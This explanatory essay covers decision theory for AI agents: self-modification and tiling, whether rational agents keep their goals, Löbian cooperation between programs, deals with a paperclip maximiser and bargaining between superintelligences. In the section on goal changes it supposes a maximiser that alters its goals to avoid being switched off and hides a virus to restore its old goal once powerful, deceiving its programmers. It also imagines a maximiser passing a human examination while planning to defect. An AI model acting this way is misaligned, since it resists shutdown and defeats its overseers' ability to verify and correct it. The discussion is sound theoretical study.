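In UDT 1.1, the later of the two versions of Dai's theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, which specifies what to do in every situation it might face. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because whatever it could make itself do later by rewriting its code, it could also plan to do without the rewrite. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's behaviour affects how well it does. It would fail if somebody could tell a real rewrite from a pretended one and paid only for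 the real one.

This theorem is a little too easy because the agent makes every future choice in one enormous calculation and has no later decisions to trust. No real agent could plan for every situation in advance, and the Vingean principle requires that the parent not know exactly what its successor will do.

An agent using the earlier version, UDT 1.0, makes each choice as it arises. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it doesn't remember the first. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to its other choice being red, whatever it chooses now, then pressing red has an expected value of 5r dollars and pressing green has an expected value of 10(1 − r) dollars. It will press red whenever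 r is above two-thirds, even though it would earn twice as much by pressing green both times. An agent in this position has reason to rewrite itself to use UDT 1.1.

A tiling result for UDT 1.0 therefore has to rule such cases out. Demski and colleagues first do so by assuming directly that the agent never falls into these traps, and then criticise their own proof for resting on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Their main theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions:

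- Each self-modification changes the agent's choice in exactly one other situation, and cannot force further self-modifications.
- Rewriting itself to do something later is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite itself and then doing that thing anyway.
- The agent expects a choice made by looking for the best option to be at least as good as the best option really is, even before it knows which option that is.
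- It is certain that the choice that looks best on its own in one situation is also part of the best combination with its choice in another.
- It knows that it decides by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will decide.

Suppose the agent could rewrite itself today so that it will buy steel tomorrow. By the second assumption, the rewrite is worth no more than leaving its code alone and buying steel tomorrow. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow. By the last three assumptions, the agent expects its own choice tomorrow to do at least as well as the second action in that combination. So it expects to gain nothing from the rewrite. It may still be indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving its code alone, but only if it expects both to serve its goal equally well.

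This is the first of the three theorems in which the agent trusts itself because of how it decides, without knowing what it will decide. But the third assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The first assumption also excludes most of what people mean by self-improvement, since a new way of reasoning would change many choices at once. Demski and colleagues present the results as sketches and say that tiling theorems are far from giving practical advice about safety.

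Demski and colleagues also hope to cover agents with limited computing power, which are unsure of things they have not yet had time to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. The obvious starting point is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs. They conjecture that some further conditions would solve this but have not proved it.

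### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

All of this work assumes that an agent judges its future self by its present goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires this. The argument concerns means-rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to whatever goals it has, whether or not those goals are reasonable. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue any goal of its own.

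In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and no longer cares about the wall on the second. According to the paper, she is not irrational at any point.

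A reader on LessWrong replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* anticipates this objection. It accepts that agents normally shouldn't deprive themselves of means they will need later, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure comes only after the goal is gone. The reader answered that the irrationality lies in neglecting the necessary means, not in the failure that follows. This seems right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, since its colour doesn't depend on whether she still cares about it.

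Much of the disagreement depends on how the agent scores its plans. It could score every future day by the goal it has now, or score each day by the goal it will have on that day. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for 100 days, and considers switching its goal to cakes at the end of the first day. The first method counts the switch as a loss of 990 paperclips, while the second counts no loss because paperclips will no longer matter to the machine. But another reader pointed out that an agent using the second method would have reason to switch at once to a goal that was very easy to satisfy. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, where agents that judge the future by their current goal resist changing it.

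Southan answered that the argument assumes neither method and does not predict that any AI will change its goal. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denied only that abandoning the goal would be instrumentally irrational. So if the argument works, it limits what we can infer from an AI's rationality alone. It does not affect the standard paperclip maximiser, whose utility function counts paperclips over the whole lifetime of the universe and therefore uses the first method by definition. Southan also thought an AI might plausibly protect its goals for other reasons, for example because developers had built it to resemble humans in this respect. Whether an AI does so depends on the particular system, and researchers can look for signs of it in today's language models.

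### When it pays to change goals

An agent that judges everything by its present goal can sometimes serve that goal by changing it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them once it is powerful, but they know it would then have no reason to keep the promise. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want.

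Suppose the machine would make a million paperclips if left alone with its original goal, but has a 90% chance of being switched off before it makes any. Its expected total is 100,000. If rewriting its goal halves its production but cuts the risk to 5%, the expected total rises to 475,000. The machine should therefore adopt the new goal, judged by the standard of the old one.

Miller and colleagues think that most such cases meet three conditions: the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else does not care how others treat it, so the usual paperclip story is unaffected. But an agent struggling to survive among equals may have to give up almost all of its original goal to become a more attractive ally. Miller and colleagues present such cases as an exception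 to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any intelligence could have almost any goal in any environment. A weaker form, on which each combination is possible in some environment, still holds.

Their argument limits Bostrom's claim about goals but doesn't overturn his reasoning, since the agent still chooses whatever would lead to more paperclips. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already allowed for such cases in 2008, when he pointed out that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers.

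A series of goal changes can end badly even if each one is sensible. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and adopt a shared goal that gives equal weight to each product. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it judged each change by the goal it had at the time.

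It could have prevented this by adding a rule to its first rewrite that any later change must also serve its original goal. But the rule would make it a less reliable ally, because the thumbtack maximiser could not be sure that its partner would keep valuing thumbtacks.

The paperclip maximiser would do better still if it could seem to change its goal without really doing so. It might hide a virus near its own code that restores the old goal once it is powerful. Its programmers and allies would expect such tricks and demand evidence that are hard to fake, so they face the parent's problem of verifying another mind, with the added difficulty that this mind may be trying to deceive them. (Löb's theorem, which stands in the parent's way, also makes it possible for some programs to cooperate by proving things about each other.)

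### A paperclip maker that fears its own successor

An agent that cannot be sure a successor would share its goal may decide not to build one. The economist Joshua Gans uses this idea to argue that a paperclip maximiser might limit itself.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts with a simple economy in which agents differ in power and can take everything from anyone weaker. The paperclip maker begins with no power but can spend resources to gain some. If it reaches power y, it gets whatever the agents below that level hold, minus the resources c(y) it spent getting there. If each extra bit of power brings in more resources than it uses, and the machine can cover each step with what it has already taken, it will keep going until it has everything, which is the usual catastrophe in economic terms.

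Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. The specialist's only aim is power, so it would spend everything it seized on getting more and return nothing to the paperclip maker. The paperclip maker would then be in the same position as the humans who first switched it on, facing a more powerful agent that has a different goal and a use for all of the paperclip maker's resources. A superintelligent paperclip maker would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. Gans claims that this greatly reduces the ways in which disaster could come about, but not that it rules disaster out.

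The conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption. If the paperclip maker could improve itself directly, or build a specialist that sought power only to make paperclips, there would be no conflict of interest and no reason to refrain. It might also build a successor without a guarantee that the successor would keep its goal. If a successor had a one-in-ten chance of keeping the goal and would then make a thousand times as many paperclips, a machine that maximised the expected number would build it.

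Progress on tiling would further weaken the restraint that Gans describes. A reliable way of passing on its goal would let an AI that cared about people improve itself safely, but it would also let a paperclip maximiser build successors without having to fear them.

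## A one-off deal between humans and a paperclip maximiser

A paperclip maximiser that needs something from humans may have to make a deal with them. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) describes a deal in which each side has a strong reason to cheat and neither can reward or punish the other afterwards.

Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a substance called S can cure. Humans can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use S to make paperclips. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can't offer to make some here or threaten to destroy them. The two sides have never dealt with each other and never will again. Just before the link between the dimensions collapses, each side gets one chance to seize extra S, but doing so destroys some of the supply. Seizing S counts as defection and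 holding back as cooperation.

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the other side does, humans save a billion more people by defecting, and the maximiser gets one more paperclip. But if both defect, each gets half of what it would have had if both had cooperated. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

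### What is wrong with the prisoners

In the usual story, the police hold two criminals in separate cells, and each faces a year in prison. A prisoner who testifies takes a year off their own sentence and adds two years to their partner's. If both stay silent they serve one year each, and if both testify they serve two.

Readers of the story are supposed to pretend that the prisoners are entirely selfish. Yudkowsky thinks people can't do this, because evolution gave them sympathy and a sense of fairness. They see mutual silence as the good outcome and look for arguments for it, whereas a selfish prisoner would look for a way to testify while the partner stayed silent.

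Moderate sympathy between the prisoners is enough to remove the dilemma. Testifying takes one year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two to the partner's, so a prisoner who cares more than half as much about the partner's years as about their own should stay silent whatever the partner does. Sympathy would lead the humans in Yudkowsky's story to cooperate in the same way only if they valued two paperclips more than a billion lives. Yudkowsky also specifies that the maximiser feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips, no pain at losing them and no sense of betrayal.

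In the comments on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reader who taught game theory objected that the numbers in such a table should already cover everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. Yudkowsky replied that this was his point, because teachers explain this rule but then illustrate it with years in prison or sums of money, which leave out much of what their students care about. With lives and paperclips, most people really would prefer to defect while the other side cooperates. An argument that humans should still cooperate therefore can't depend on cooperation being nice.

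### Three ways to decide

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action that causes the best outcome. The two sides choose separately, so nothing the humans do can cause the maximiser to cooperate. Whether it cooperates or defects, the humans save a billion more people by defecting, so under this theory they should defect. A maximiser that followed the same theory would defect too, leaving a billion survivors and one paperclip.

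The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter thought that truly rational players would do better. In a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985), he invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend made a single choice, which applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing.

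Hofstadter reasoned that if logic determines the right choice, all perfectly rational players will make the same one, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. The players get $57 each if they all cooperate and $19 each if they all defect, so each should cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

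Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. One of the cooperators had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector. The result shows that a group of very bright people may not all accept Hofstadter's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about players who all do. Hofstadter agreed that anyone who believes their choice is independent of everyone else's should defect.

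If the humans and the maximiser were both superrational, they would cooperate despite their different goals. The table is symmetric if one paperclip is treated as equal in value to a billion lives, so an argument that convinces one side should convince the other.

Logical decision theory reaches a similar answer without assuming that all rational agents think alike. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a version in which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. In the paper's example, a woman plays against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

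If the woman follows causal decision theory, she defects for the extra thousand dollars. Her twin does the same, and they leave with $1,000 each. If she follows functional decision theory, she treats both choices as the output of one procedure, so she doesn't consider outcomes in which they choose differently. She and her twin both cooperate, and each gets $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, both will show that 6,288 plus 1,048 is 7,336.

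Evidential decision theory also favours cooperating with a twin, because cooperating would be good news about what the twin will do, but it differs from functional decision theory in other cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion in some people's arteries makes them love smoking and also gives them cancer. On the standard evidential theory, a person should avoid smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. On the causal and functional theories, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on what they decide. The functional theory therefore favours cooperation between humans and maximisers only if one side's choice depends on how the other decides, and not merely if they tend to make the same choice. Such a dependence could exist, for instance, because they use the same procedure or because one has an accurate model of the other.

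Causal decision theorists reply that the twin's choice is outside the woman's control, so by cooperating she gives up a thousand dollars for nothing. They say the same about leaving the visible $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if the predictor expected the agent to do so. In their view, these cases reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards an action anyone can take, no matter how they came to take it. Philosophers still disagree about this. But if the maximiser's choice has nothing to do with the humans' choice, all of these theories favour defecting.

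### When cooperation pays

How much dependence is enough can be worked out from the table. Let p be the probability that the maximiser cooperates if humans cooperate, and q the probability that it cooperates if they defect. The expected number of lives saved, in billions, is

- 2p if humans cooperate,
- 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q if humans defect.

Cooperating saves more lives if p − q is greater than one half. A causal decision theorist always sets p equal to q here, because the humans' choice has no effect on the maximiser's, and so always defects.

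*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions match 80% of the time instead of always. The table below includes that case.

| How the maximiser chooses | p | q | Expected lives if humans cooperate | Expected lives if humans defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always as humans do | 100% | 0% | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| As humans do 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
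| As humans do 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Almost always cooperates, whatever humans do | 99% | 99% | 1.98 billion | 2.98 billion |

In the last row, the maximiser is nearly certain to cooperate, yet humans do best by defecting, because their choice doesn't affect what it does. The calculation is the same for the maximiser, with paperclips in place of billions of lives. It should cooperate only if doing so raises the probability that humans cooperate by more than 50 percentage points.

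Yudkowsky doesn't specify how either side decides or what it knows about the other, so his story doesn't settle what the humans should do. When readers took him to be recommending defection, he answered, "I didn't say I would defect." In a postscript to *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, he adds that two rational agents can sometimes both cooperate in a one-off dilemma, if each will cooperate when it expects the other to.

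### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can meet this condition if each can read the other's code before choosing. The simplest method is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But two such programs will defect against each other if their code differs at all. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its choice, but if the opponent is also simulating the program, neither simulation ever finishes.

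*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof, in standard arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

Suppose the humans send one FairBot to decide about substance S, and the maximiser sends another, written in a different programming language. The two programs cooperate, though it may seem that each will wait for the other and neither will find a proof. Let J be the statement that both programs cooperate.

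1. The code of each program shows that it will cooperate if there is a proof that the other will.
2. A proof of J would prove that each program cooperates. By step 1, both would then cooperate, and J would be true.
3. Arithmetic is strong enough to prove step 2, so it proves "if J is provable, then J".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves J. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

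The humans save two billion people and the maximiser gets two paperclips. They can cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that kept a parent agent from trusting its own successor.

FairBot has the drawback that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could have defected at no risk and saved another billion people. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. (It looks for this proof in a slightly stronger theory, since otherwise it could not cooperate with copies of itself.) The humans' choice between the two programs would lead to these results:

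| Humans' program | Maximiser's program always cooperates | Maximiser's program always defects | Maximiser sends FairBot or PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips |
| PrudentBot | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against these opponents, but no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to whether their results show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-off dilemmas, mainly because the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations to find their proofs.

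### Why humans may not qualify

Humans can't hand over their source code, but a superintelligence might predict them very well without it. Accurate prediction alone would not make it cooperate, because the maximiser gets one more paperclip by defecting whatever it foresees. It gets three instead of two if humans cooperate, and one instead of none if they defect. It has a reason to cooperate only if it expects that humans would have defected if it were going to defect, so humans must also be able to predict the maximiser.

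Suppose that humans examine the maximiser and cooperate only if they judge that it will cooperate. If they judge correctly 80% of the time, the maximiser can expect 1.6 paperclips from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it should cooperate. If they are right only 70% of the time, the numbers are reversed, so it should defect. The humans therefore have to be right more than 75% of the time about a mind that may be far more intelligent than theirs. A maximiser that planned to defect would also try to pass the examination, and if it passed as often as one that planned to cooperate, the examination would be useless. Humans would have the same trouble if they were bargaining for their own survival.

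People are not very good at reading even each other. Barasz and colleagues write that people's abilities to do so "bear only the slightest analogy" to what the programs in their paper do. A paperclip maximiser would presumably be harder to read than another person, who has a similar brain and similar feelings.

Humans wouldn't need to examine the maximiser if they knew that it reasoned as they do. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld applies Hofstadter's idea to agents in distant parts of the universe whose values differ from ours. He argues that if we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that this gives humans or early AIs much practical guidance. In the model of decision-making he sketches, an agent's choices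 plausibly match those of agents with the same values much more closely than those of other agents. If that is right, a paperclip maximiser's choice may depend closely on what other paperclip maximisers would do and hardly at all on what humans would do.

The maximiser might not follow logical decision theory. If it followed causal decision theory instead, it would defect even against an exact copy of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi came to favour causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on dilemmas like the one with the psychological twin. The result covers only one model, but it is a reason not to assume that a capable AI will adopt logical decision theory by itself.

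Humans who know they can't meet the condition should defect. If the maximiser defects too, defecting will save a billion people, whereas cooperating would save nobody.

### Does a wish for paperclips count for anything?

So far, the only reason for humans to cooperate has been to save more human lives. Humans might also have a moral reason to cooperate, if the maximiser's desire for paperclips matters in itself.

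In *Being nicer than Clippy* (a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues that other agents' wishes carry some weight. He observes that Yudkowsky's story casts the maximiser as an adversary and discourages sympathy for what it wants. This makes it easy to forget that its wishes might count, though he adds that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse the conclusion that they don't. Carlsmith thinks that humans at their best not only like better things than Clippy does but also care what others want. On his view, if some aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them. He doesn't think that satisfying preferences is all that matters, partly because some agents are sadists.

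Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to spend their own money on paperclips. They stack boxes of them in their gardens and garages, and the richer ones own warehouses. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, without suffering, should probably also leave it mostly alone, even if they had the power to take over. But he thinks people may defend themselves against a maximiser that tries to kill them, and he would consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly all the matter within reach became paperclips, even if this violated nobody's rights.

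Carlsmith's view doesn't imply that humans should give up any of substance S for the maximiser's sake. He recommends helping agents with different values when this requires little sacrifice, and here humans would have to sacrifice a billion lives to provide two paperclips. Humans could give the maximiser's wishes some weight and still face the same dilemma, provided they valued a paperclip at less than half a billion lives. But if, for example, some of S were too impure to cure anyone, his view would give humans a reason to let the maximiser have it, even if they got nothing in return.

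The opposing view is that an agent that feels nothing is no worse off without its paperclips, so humans owe it nothing. Barasz and colleagues also give the example of a cold virus, which pursues something like a goal but earns no consideration for it. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and spread the virus. The virus could mutate and put them in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This has the form of a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody thinks the patient should repay it by infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues add that if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, the host might well negotiate with it. But the host would do so out of self-interest, not because the virus had a moral claim.

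Carlsmith would draw a line somewhere between simple things and sophisticated agents, though he admits he has only a rough idea where, so he needn't give any weight to what a virus "wants". He suggests looking at how far something acts as an agent, how sophisticated its thinking is, and whether it would have been a good partner to cooperate with in other circumstances. A paperclip maximiser could meet all three standards without feeling anything.

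He is unusually open to the idea that such an agent deserves tolerance and respect, partly because he doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough to decide the matter. Aliens with a different concept might find that human minds lacked some feature they considered essential, and conclude that humans didn't matter morally. Yudkowsky can stipulate that his maximiser feels nothing, but people who met a real one might have to decide how to treat it before they knew whether it felt anything.

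## Two maximisers with different goals meet

Two paperclip maximisers have nothing to fight over if each wants paperclips to exist anywhere, whoever makes them. Yudkowsky's standard definition describes such agents, because it counts paperclips regardless of who owns them. If one had better factories, the other would hand over its steel. They might disagree about how to build a factory, but each would adopt the other's design if it learned that design was better.

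If each maximiser wants only paperclips that it owns or makes itself, they can't both use the same bar of steel, and their goals conflict as much as if they wanted different products. A small difference in what counts as a paperclip can have the same effect. An agent that counts only metal paperclips and one that counts only plastic ones would compete for energy and space.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a plainer conflict in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs expand until they meet. Neither has any use for the other's product, but Alexander thought they would do better to agree on a compromise between their goals and pursue it jointly than to fight until one is gone. People now call such an agreement a values handshake.

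### What a war would waste

Either agent might lose the war and be wiped out. Both would have to make weapons from matter that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party. A losing superintelligence might also destroy what it could not keep. Alexander's extreme example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy the universe. He adds that two superintelligences could probably predict who would win, which would make the fighting unnecessary.

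The political scientist James Fearon had already made the general argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He points out that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to reach the same settlement without a war. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from making a deal beforehand, not only that each had something to gain.

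Call the paperclip maximiser A and the thumbtack maximiser B, and let everything they could divide add up to 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the war would destroy 20% of everything, and the winner would take the rest. If each agent's utility rises in a straight line with its share, they can expect the following from a war:

- A: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- B: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Fighting is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, which adds up to only 0.80. War would destroy the other 0.20, and a deal lets them share it. B needs more than 0.32 to prefer peace, so A must get less than 0.68. Any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. In this example, its width equals the fraction that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

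The range does not determine which deal they make. Alexander suggests dividing in proportion to strength, which would give A 0.60. Sharing the savings from peace equally would give A 0.48 plus half of 0.20, or 0.58. Either deal beats war for both sides, but the 2% of the total stakes that separates them still matters to both agents, because each always wants more.

### Why rational agents might still fight

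Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He considers a third reason, that some stakes can't be divided, but thinks it is much weaker.

Private information can make both sides too optimistic. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will hold out for 0.48 and B for 0.56. These demands add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to share. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from something only one side knows. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but each could also gain by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans.

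Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and Japan might have lost the advantage by explaining how it meant to win.

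War can also break out when both sides agree about who would win. Suppose A can't see whether B has protected part of its territory. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B would accept 0.32 and a 20% chance that B would fight rather than accept less than 0.42. A can make one offer.

| A's offer to B | What A expects | Risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 0.58 for certain | None |
| 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.64 | 20% |

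A does better on average with the low offer, so it runs a one-in-five risk of a war that neither side wants. Asking B how well protected it is would not help, because B would claim to be well protected in either case. States try to prove such claims with actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon notes that these actions can themselves raise the risk of war.

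Superintelligences might do better by building a machine to inspect B's defences and agreeing in advance that B gets a larger share if the inspection confirms its claim. But B would have to be sure that the machine could not leak what it saw, and if B asked for an inspection, A would learn from the request alone that there was something to find.

Deals can fail even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise, and there may be no later chance to punish a cheat. The same is true of a one-off deal with a maximiser.

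Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did. A surprise attack is then worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 to A and 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 to B. A deal that removed the temptation to attack would have to give them a total of 1.04, which is more than there is to divide. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every stable deal between states, but even a smaller advantage narrows the range of stable deals.

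A shift in power causes a similar problem. If A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9, B can expect 0.32 from a war now but only 0.08 from a war later. A would like to promise B a good share for ever, but once A is stronger it will have no reason to give B more than about 0.08. If 1% of all future production will take place before the shift, A can offer at most all of that 1% and 0.08 of the rest, or about 0.09 in total, so B does better to attack now. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. The problem is worse for patient agents, because the years before the shift matter very little to them. The rising agent could sometimes prevent the war by giving away the source of its new strength.

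Keeping the peace also uses up resources, and *The Causes of War*, a university lecture, lists this as a separate cause of war between rational parties. If A and B had to use a quarter of everything to guard their border for ever, they would have 0.75 left to share. A war that settled the matter would leave 0.80, so no peaceful division could be better than war for both.

The difficulty behind Fearon's weaker reason, indivisible stakes, can arise even for agents that can divide the universe atom by atom, because of how they value their shares. Suppose each agent's utility is the square of its share, so that it prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. War then gives A an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.384, the same as a certain share of 0.62. It gives B 0.256, the same as a certain share of 0.51. These shares add up to more than 1, so no division can give both agents that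 much.

They could still draw lots. A lottery that gives A everything with probability 0.6 and B everything otherwise has the same odds as the war but destroys nothing, so both prefer it. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars between families. But the loser has to accept the result, and may still be strong enough to fight. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

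### Dividing the universe or merging

A and B could divide the universe along a border, but each would have to keep trusting or watching the other. They could also merge. Wei Dai, whose decision theory appeared in the discussion of tiling agents, compared these options in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (2008).

Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get everyone in the larger company to work towards its aims. Dai thinks two AIs could avoid that drawback by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and property. Each would need to check the new AI only while they were building it, which he expects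 to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

Merging removes the commitment problems because, once the new agent controls everything, no other agent is left to break the deal. There is no border to guard and no rival that could gain by striking first or growing faster.

Merging can also make better use of resources. For example, a northern region might yield either 100 paperclips or 50 thumbtacks, and a southern region either 50 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. If A and B each took half of both regions, they would make 75 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks. A merged agent would make paperclips in the north and thumbtacks in the south, producing 100 of each. Two separate agents could reach the same result by trading, but only if each trusted the other to deliver. If an object counted as both a paperclip and a thumbtack, the merged agent would also prefer to make that, whereas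 neither original agent would have a special reason to.

Dai suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. Minds that could not merge might each rewrite their goals to match, with a trusted third party checking that they had done so. He noticed that this process might stop with two groups left, because there would be no third party to check them.

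### A weighted sum can leave one side with nothing

Alexander's merged agent fills the universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Dai's agent maximises a weighted average of the two utility functions. The two proposals can lead to very different results, although they sound the same.

If paperclips and thumbtacks use the same amount of matter, and there is enough for 1,000 items, then giving paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.4 produces these scores:

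| What the merged agent makes | Score: 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 paperclips | 600 |
| 600 paperclips and 400 thumbtacks | 520 |
| 1,000 thumbtacks | 400 |

Every thumbtack uses matter that would score more as a paperclip, so the merged agent makes no thumbtacks, and B would have done better to fight. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because every mix then has the same score and the agent has no reason to choose a 60–40 split.

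A policy is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The 60–40 mix maximises the sum with equal weights, but so does every other mix that uses up the matter. The weights can therefore leave several policies tied for best, and some of these may be worse for one party than having no deal. Critch (2017) acknowledges this limit in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

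The weights cause no such trouble in the two-region example. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent scores most by turning the northern region into paperclips and the southern region into thumbtacks, so it makes both. But even here the weights are not shares, because the agent would do the same with any weight for paperclips between one-third and two-thirds.

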